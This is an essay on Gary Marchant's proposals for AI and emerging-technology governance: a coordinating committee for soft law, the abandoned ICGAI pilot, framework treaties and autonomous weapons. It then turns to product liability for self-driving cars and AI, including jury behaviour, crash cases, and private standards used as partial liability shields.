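| Evaluation | Score programmes on their measures and on compliance with their goals |
| Stakeholder forum | Give interested groups a place to discuss issues and write recommendations |
| Trusted source | Inform journalists, scholars and the public |
| Convener | Bring parties together to negotiate a solution to a particular problem |

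The committee could also help enforce voluntary rules indirectly, for instance by working with insurers on suitable conditions for cover, or by endorsing a standard so that courts would take it more seriously.

The studies of companies' commitments already provide much of the evaluation without any committee. They also show why Marchant and Wallach worry about credibility, since readers may discount a grade if they think the grader has an agenda.

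The 2015 article does not settle who would pay. The closest precedent, the International Council on Nanotechnology, relied mainly on industry members that paid $50,000 a year, which made some advocacy groups reluctant to join. Marchant and Wallach therefore advise against relying on industry money alone. They suggest funding through legislation, a private foundation or a mix of sources, as at the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and car makers fund together.

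They don't settle how to choose the staff either, though they hope respected retired leaders from business, government, the military or universities would take up the cause. They also admit that the committee would need credibility and influence, and that it couldn't gain either without the other.

The committee's mandate is another difficulty, because it would have to look for voluntary solutions first and turn to legislation only when these were impossible or insufficient. Marchant and Wallach put this more bluntly in the slides for a 2013 talk, *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*: "Mandated to avoid regulation where possible". Someone who thinks AI needs binding law would be unlikely to accept such a committee as an honest broker. Marchant and Wallach also asked in the slides whether the idea was "hopelessly naive", and they repeated the phrase in 2015 before arguing that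 the idea was worth a trial.

### What came of the pilot

Marchant and Wallach recommended starting with AI or synthetic biology, where opinions were not yet fixed. A pilot for AI and robotics, called Building Global Infrastructure, began in 2016. It was meant to create a global committee alongside national or regional ones. The global committee would handle cross-border issues and identify good practice, which the other committees could adapt to local needs. This would particularly help poorer countries that cannot write their own standards.

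The first step was to be a global congress in a fairly neutral country. Wallach and Marchant wanted it to set preliminary guidelines on algorithms that people cannot fully explain, including when not to use them.

The International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) planned to meet in Prague in April 2020, but the organisers called off the meeting six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic. They rescheduled it for May 2021 but held two online events that spring instead, according to the World Technology Network's *International Congress for the Governance of Artifical Intelligence (ICGAI)*. The initiative ended that year. The pilot's main product was a proposal for a Global Governance Network for AI, and it did not lead to a working committee.

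The pandemic was bad luck, but other organisations were also starting similar work. At the first online event, recorded in Carnegie Council's *Catalyzing Cooperation* (2021), the UN official Maria-Francesca Spatolisano described a planned UN advisory body on AI that would share good practice, exchange views on standards and compliance, and offer guidance on trustworthy AI. Wallach thought it looked "very similar" to his own group's proposal, but wondered whether it would be effective.

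The UN body's planned tasks overlap with the committee's work as a clearinghouse, forum and trusted source. Spatolisano did not mention scoring programmes, warning of new problems or negotiating solutions to particular gaps, and of these, scoring matters most for enforcement. The UN body was also meant to help countries build expertise, a task the committee lacked.

The UN set up the body in 2023 with 39 members. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the body's preliminary report did not specify how closely the world's AI institutions should be linked, so it left Marchant and Wallach's main question unanswered. The Endowment also found that the search for a single global institution had faded and that many people expected several overlapping ones. Having several institutions makes coordination more necessary, but it also makes it harder for any one body to coordinate the others. The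 UN has since added a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) offers advice on making that process inclusive and ensuring it leads to action.

In 2023, Wallach drew on expert workshops and was still looking for a coordinator. In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, he, Reuel and Kaspersen proposed a Global AI Observatory to do work that existing institutions had neglected. They noted, for example, that there was no comprehensive international register of AI incidents.

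### Framework conventions and military robots

Marchant has also considered treaties. *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?* (2006), which he wrote with fellow law professors Kenneth Abbott and Douglas Sylvester, discusses a treaty that would begin with general commitments and add detailed protocols later. Governments used this method to protect the ozone layer, signing a general convention in Vienna in 1985 and agreeing in Montreal two years later to limit particular chemicals.

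A framework convention suits a new technology because governments can start cooperating before they agree on the risks. But they may never get beyond generalities. The 1992 climate convention led to the Kyoto Protocol five years later, but the United States never ratified it. Governments never adopted a framework convention for nanotechnology.

In *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), Marchant and several co-authors considered the harder case of weapons that could kill without human control. They called for national and international discussion before armies deployed such weapons. Their options ranged from soft law, such as ethical principles in national policy, to changes in the law of war and binding treaties. Marchant said in 2021 that his project had not done much on military AI, though he found the subject "really troubling".

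Indirect enforcement is weak for military uses, because an army does not need liability insurance or a journal's approval. Companies that supply armies can set their own limits, but these are voluntary too. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026.

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. They did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Most of the options that Marchant and his co-authors described in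 2011 therefore remain open. Experts have two years to draft a text, so they may not finish until late 2028.

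## Deciding who pays when an autonomous system causes harm

Marchant counts on injury lawsuits to give voluntary rules some force, but he also worries that the threat of lawsuits could keep safer products off the road. A self-driving car could prevent most crashes and still bring its manufacturer more claims than an ordinary car does. His preferred remedy has shifted over the years from legal immunity towards private standards.

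### Negligence and product liability

Someone injured in an American car crash usually relies on one of two legal theories. In a negligence claim, the injured person argues that a driver or company fell short of the standard of care, the level of caution a court expects. In a product liability claim, the injured person argues that a product was defective, and even a careful company can sometimes lose.

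Lawyers distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw in a particular unit, such as a brake line that was already cracked when the car left the factory. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk that the manufacturer could reasonably have known about. A design defect is a flaw in the design, and Marchant expects most disputes over self-driving vehicles to be about design. In most states, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Some states ask instead whether the product was as safe as a reasonable consumer would expect.

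If a company showed reckless disregard for safety, a jury can add punitive damages to the compensation. These can be many times larger than the victim's losses.

### Why a safer car could attract more lawsuits

Marchant and Lindor (2012) wrote *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System* before any company had put a self-driving vehicle on the market. Drivers cause most crashes today, and their insurers usually pay. Marchant and Lindor argue that if the car drives itself, there is no driver to blame, so injured people will sue the manufacturer. They could also sue a programmer or a parts supplier, but the manufacturer is responsible for the finished product and usually has the most money.

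Marchant and Lindor expect courts to ask whether the manufacturer's particular system could have been safer. Courts would then compare it with a slightly better version of the same software rather than with a human driver, even though the manufacturer would prefer to argue that its cars crash less often than human drivers do.

Hindsight makes that comparison very hard for a manufacturer to win. Engineers can't foresee every situation on the road, and they could keep making small improvements forever. After a crash, the injured person's expert needs to find only one improvement that would have prevented it. The jury weighs the small cost of that change against a death or a serious injury. In principle, the law judges a manufacturer on what it knew when it built the car, but Marchant and Lindor doubt that juries can disregard the crash. They think a company has a much better chance if the flaw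 was hard to foresee or fix and came from a trade-off inherent in the safer design.

They support this with examples of products that improve safety overall but still attract lawsuits. Vaccine makers faced so many claims that Congress limited their liability in 1986. General Motors fitted one of its vehicles with passenger airbags when no federal rule required them. The airbags failed to open in a collision with a lorry, and a jury awarded the injured woman and her family $18.5 million.

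GM's defense in its pickup truck cases comes closest to the argument a self-driving car company would want to make. GM had put the truck's fuel tank on the side, outside the frame, which raised the risk of fire in a side impact. The company argued that the truck was at least as safe as most vehicles across all types of crashes, since a rear tank has its own dangers. Juries largely ignored this argument, and one awarded $101 million in punitive damages.

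These cases show that an overall safety benefit is a poor defence, but they are weaker evidence of what liability finally costs. A jury awarded the $101 million, but a Georgia appeals court ordered a new trial in 1994. Airbags also stayed in cars despite lawsuits, partly because a later federal rule required them.

### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how claims could rise while crashes fall. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast.

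Marchant and Lindor cite a federal survey of 5,471 crashes. Investigators attributed 5,096 mainly to the driver, 130 to the vehicle and 135 to the road or weather. Suppose manufacturers are liable for the 130 vehicle-related crashes, and self-driving cars then prevent 80% of all crashes. About 1,094 remain. If manufacturers are liable for half of those, they face 547 claims, more than four times as many as before, even though there are 4,377 fewer crashes.

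The result depends heavily on the manufacturers' share. They would break even at about 12% (130 of 1,094). Below that share, self-driving cars would reduce the manufacturers' claims as well as everyone else's.

The survey assigned causes, not legal fault, so the starting figure of 130 is only a stand-in for the number of claims. Few crashes lead to a case against a car maker. Marchant and Bazzi report in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020) that fewer than 50 vehicle product liability cases a year had recently been resolved, compared with thousands of negligence cases against drivers.

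However, more claims need not make the product unprofitable. Drivers already pay for crashes through their insurance premiums. If manufacturers take over these costs and the total is smaller, they can raise their prices, and owners can pay the difference out of what they save on insurance. Marchant and Lindor reply that buyers undervalue protection against future risks and so won't pay enough for it. That may be true of someone choosing a family car, but a robotaxi company can include the cost in each fare.

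### What juries might do

Marchant wrote the 2020 article with Rida Bazzi, a computer scientist at ASU. They accept that a manufacturer should usually pay when its self-driving car runs a red light or leaves its lane. They worry more about crashes that somebody else caused. The car's sensors can detect objects in the dark and in every direction, so a lawyer can nearly always argue that the car should have avoided the crash.

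Marchant and Bazzi's main example is a 2017 collision in San Francisco. A Chevrolet Bolt operated by Cruise, GM's self-driving unit, began to change lanes and then moved back, and a motorcyclist riding between two lanes ran into it. The police report blamed only the motorcyclist, who walked away from the scene. He later sued GM, which settled on undisclosed terms. Marchant and Bazzi doubt that a lawyer would have taken the case against an ordinary car. They also warn that a quick settlement encourages more suits.

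The 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. A human driver would probably have hit her too, because she was crossing an unlit road at night. But the car's laser sensor reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, and Uber had disabled the automatic braking. If a court had used a human driver as the benchmark, it would have excused Uber for switching off a system that could have saved her. The case therefore gives some support to the stricter test that Marchant and Lindor feared.

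Marchant and Bazzi expect jurors to be hard on self-driving cars for several psychological reasons. People tend to overestimate risks from technology that is unfamiliar and outside their control. They also get especially angry when a safety product hurts someone, a reaction psychologists call "betrayal aversion". A company that advertises its cars as safe may therefore make jurors angrier after a crash.

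Jurors also dislike seeing a company put a price on safety. In 1999 a California jury awarded $4.9 billion against GM, nearly all of it punitive, after seeing a 1973 memo that weighed the costs and benefits of a safer fuel tank. GM had rejected a design that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. In experiments, mock jurors imposed larger punitive awards on companies that had done a cost-benefit analysis than on companies that had not. This could discourage a manufacturer from studying a risk at all.

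Other factors favour the manufacturer. Jurors often consider the number of accidents but not the number of trips, which helps a company with few accidents. Large punitive awards have also tended to follow many crashes caused by the same fault, but a company can correct a fault across its whole fleet with a software update.

Most of this evidence comes from experiments or from trials over other products. Large awards can also fall sharply after the verdict. Marchant and Bazzi cite a $2 billion verdict over the weedkiller Roundup, which the trial judge reduced to $86 million.

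### From immunity to safety standards

In 2012, Marchant and Lindor considered three ways to protect manufacturers of self-driving cars from liability. A company could argue that the owner knowingly accepted the risk, but many courts reject that defence, and it would not apply to people in other cars. Congress or a state could limit liability by statute, as Congress did for nuclear power, small aircraft and childhood vaccines. Or the federal highway-safety regulator could write vehicle standards that override state injury law, an effect lawyers call preemption. They admitted that legal protection would weaken the incentive to keep improving safety, but thought it might still be better to have imperfect self-driving cars sooner.

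Eight years later, Marchant and Bazzi preferred safety standards agreed on by experts, which juries could measure a company against. They thought preempting every product liability claim would be "too radical" because it would remove both the deterrent and the victims' compensation. They suggested a separate compensation scheme, like the one for vaccines, if standards proved insufficient.

John Villasenor had already argued that there was little need for special protection. In *Products Liability and Driverless Cars*, a 2014 paper for Brookings, he pointed out that American courts had adapted product liability to one new technology after another and could do so again. He also opposed broad federal preemption. On this view, occasional large verdicts help manufacturers learn which risks to fix. Marchant replies that verdicts are a misleading guide, because juries judge one crash in hindsight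 and never see the people the technology saved.

### The record so far

The safety data for driverless cars are encouraging. *Swords and Shields* (Marchant, 2025) cites an analysis by the insurer Swiss Re of 25 million miles driven by Waymo, Google's sister company. It found that Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Some of the co-authors worked for Waymo, but insurance claims are harder to present selectively than a company's own crash reports. Deaths are too rare for 25 million miles to show whether they have also fallen.

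These figures are especially useful because they count claims, which are Marchant's concern. Waymo had about 8% of the injury claims that human drivers would have had. The federal survey attributed only 2.4% of crashes mainly to the vehicle, so on a rough comparison Waymo still bears more liability than a traditional car maker. But the total is small enough that a taxi business should be able to insure it. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, so the 2012 warning that liability might block the technology looks too pessimistic.

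The largest verdict so far concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which still requires a person to supervise the car. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash involving the system. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when his car killed a young woman and seriously injured her companion. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

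The size of the punitive award and the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla had oversold the system both fit what Marchant and Bazzi predicted. But the jury put most of the blame on the driver, and the car had not replaced him. The verdict is therefore poor evidence that juries will punish the maker of a driverless car that has a better safety record than human drivers.

A closer test came in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise settled with her for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Bloomberg. As Marchant and Bazzi expected, the company paid even though somebody else had started the accident, but its car had clearly made her injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information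 about the dragging. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. Losing the permits and the public's trust probably harmed Cruise more than the settlement.

### Private standards in court

In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant argues that a company that follows recognised safety standards should get a "partial shield" in court, and that an injured person could use a company's failure to follow them as a "partial sword". Whether the company followed the standards would be evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but would not bind the jury.

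Standards bodies have already written several standards for self-driving vehicles. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, such as a working sensor misreading an unusual scene. UL 4600 requires a company to write a "safety case" that lists the hazards, explains why the vehicle can handle them and provides the supporting tests. The federal regulator has said binding standards could be premature, so a jury may have little else to judge by.

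Most American courts already allow this kind of evidence. In 2011, a federal court in New Jersey found that a staircase's failure to meet a voluntary standard was enough evidence of a defect to go to a jury. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that Toyota could use industry custom to help show that its design was reasonable. Pennsylvania is the exception. Its highest court held in 2023 that a manufacturer cannot defend a strict product liability claim by showing that it met industry standards, because strict liability depends on the product's safety rather than the company's conduct.

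Marchant expects standards to matter most for punitive damages, since it is hard to call a company reckless if it followed the best expert guidance available. But the Georgia court held that punitive damages were not ruled out even though GM's pickup met the federal standard for side impacts. Courts have also allowed them where a company met a standard but knew of a remaining danger and did nothing.

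A larger practical problem is that when Marchant wrote in 2025, no manufacturer had publicly committed to following any of the standards for self-driving vehicles, even though manufacturers' experts had helped write them. He thinks partial protection from liability would give companies a reason to commit. Until they do, a company's failure to comply is fairly weak evidence against it, because courts give more weight to a standard that the whole industry has accepted. Nobody offered independent certification against these standards either, so a jury would have to decide whether a company had complied with a long technical document.

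Ronen Avraham, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in February 2026, supports partial protection but warns that full immunity would encourage manufacturers to push for weak standards and then rely on them to avoid liability. His earlier proposal for medical malpractice would give full immunity to doctors who followed approved guidelines, but would make the organisations that wrote the guidelines liable for any that were unreasonably dangerous. Standards bodies for self-driving vehicles do not face that liability.

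### Liability shields for AI

Marchant has since extended the idea from vehicles to AI in general. In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, he and Jordan Buckwald propose that states give a liability shield to AI systems that conform to "recognized comprehensive risk management standards". They argue that the federal government is not regulating AI and is threatening states that do, while a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. A shield would avoid both problems because it rewards companies for managing risk without requiring them to do so.

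Two likely candidates are ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Outside auditors can certify a company against ISO 42001, but NIST offers no certificate for its framework. If a state accepted a company's own claim of compliance, courts would face the same problem of proof that Marchant found with vehicles.

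Both documents also deal mainly with how an organisation manages risk. A company could assign responsibilities, keep good records and review its risks every year, and still release a dangerous product. The case for a shield is therefore weaker for AI in general than for self-driving cars, where a standard such as UL 4600 requires evidence about the vehicle itself. Marchant has a stake in the subject, because his IEEE group is drafting a standard of this kind.

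Some states already use such standards in their laws. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, so the defence protects a company from state penalties but not from lawsuits that injured people bring under ordinary law.

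According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations*, Colorado's 2024 AI law was the first in the country to require companies using AI for certain important decisions to adopt a risk-management programme in line with NIST, ISO 42001 or a similar framework. The law also gave companies that followed a framework a legal defence, but the state has since revised it. The Forum adds that courts are already using NIST's framework to help define reasonable care, even without a statute. If so, companies may not need a new law to get part of the benefit that Marchant and Buckwald propose.

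AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that AI does not need its own liability rules. It opposes laws that penalise AI users more heavily, but the same reasoning counts against special protection. If general law can handle AI, it is hard to see why a company should escape a claim because its product contains AI.

### Deterrence and compensation

The strongest reason to limit a liability shield is that someone has to pay for an injury, and if the company is immune, that will be the victim, the victim's health insurer or the public. An immune company also has less reason to fix dangers that the standard doesn't cover, and standards are most likely to have gaps when the technology is new.

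A shield against only punitive damages would avoid much of this. Victims could still recover their losses from the companies responsible. The shield would also address what Marchant and Bazzi consider the greatest liability risk for manufacturers. The rule could make an exception for companies that hid a known danger, as courts already do.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a different arrangement for the most capable AI systems. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that volunteered, in exchange for protection from injury claims over their customers' misuse of the models. The certifiers would be responsible for checking conformity, and government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority. But victims of misuse could be left able to claim only against the person who misused the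 model, who may have no money or be impossible to find.

Congress dealt with the same difficulty for childhood vaccines by protecting manufacturers and creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A similar fund could work for crashes, where the injuries are familiar and insurers know how to price them. A fund for AI in general would be much harder to design because it would have to put a value on harms as different as a wrong diagnosis and a biased hiring decision.
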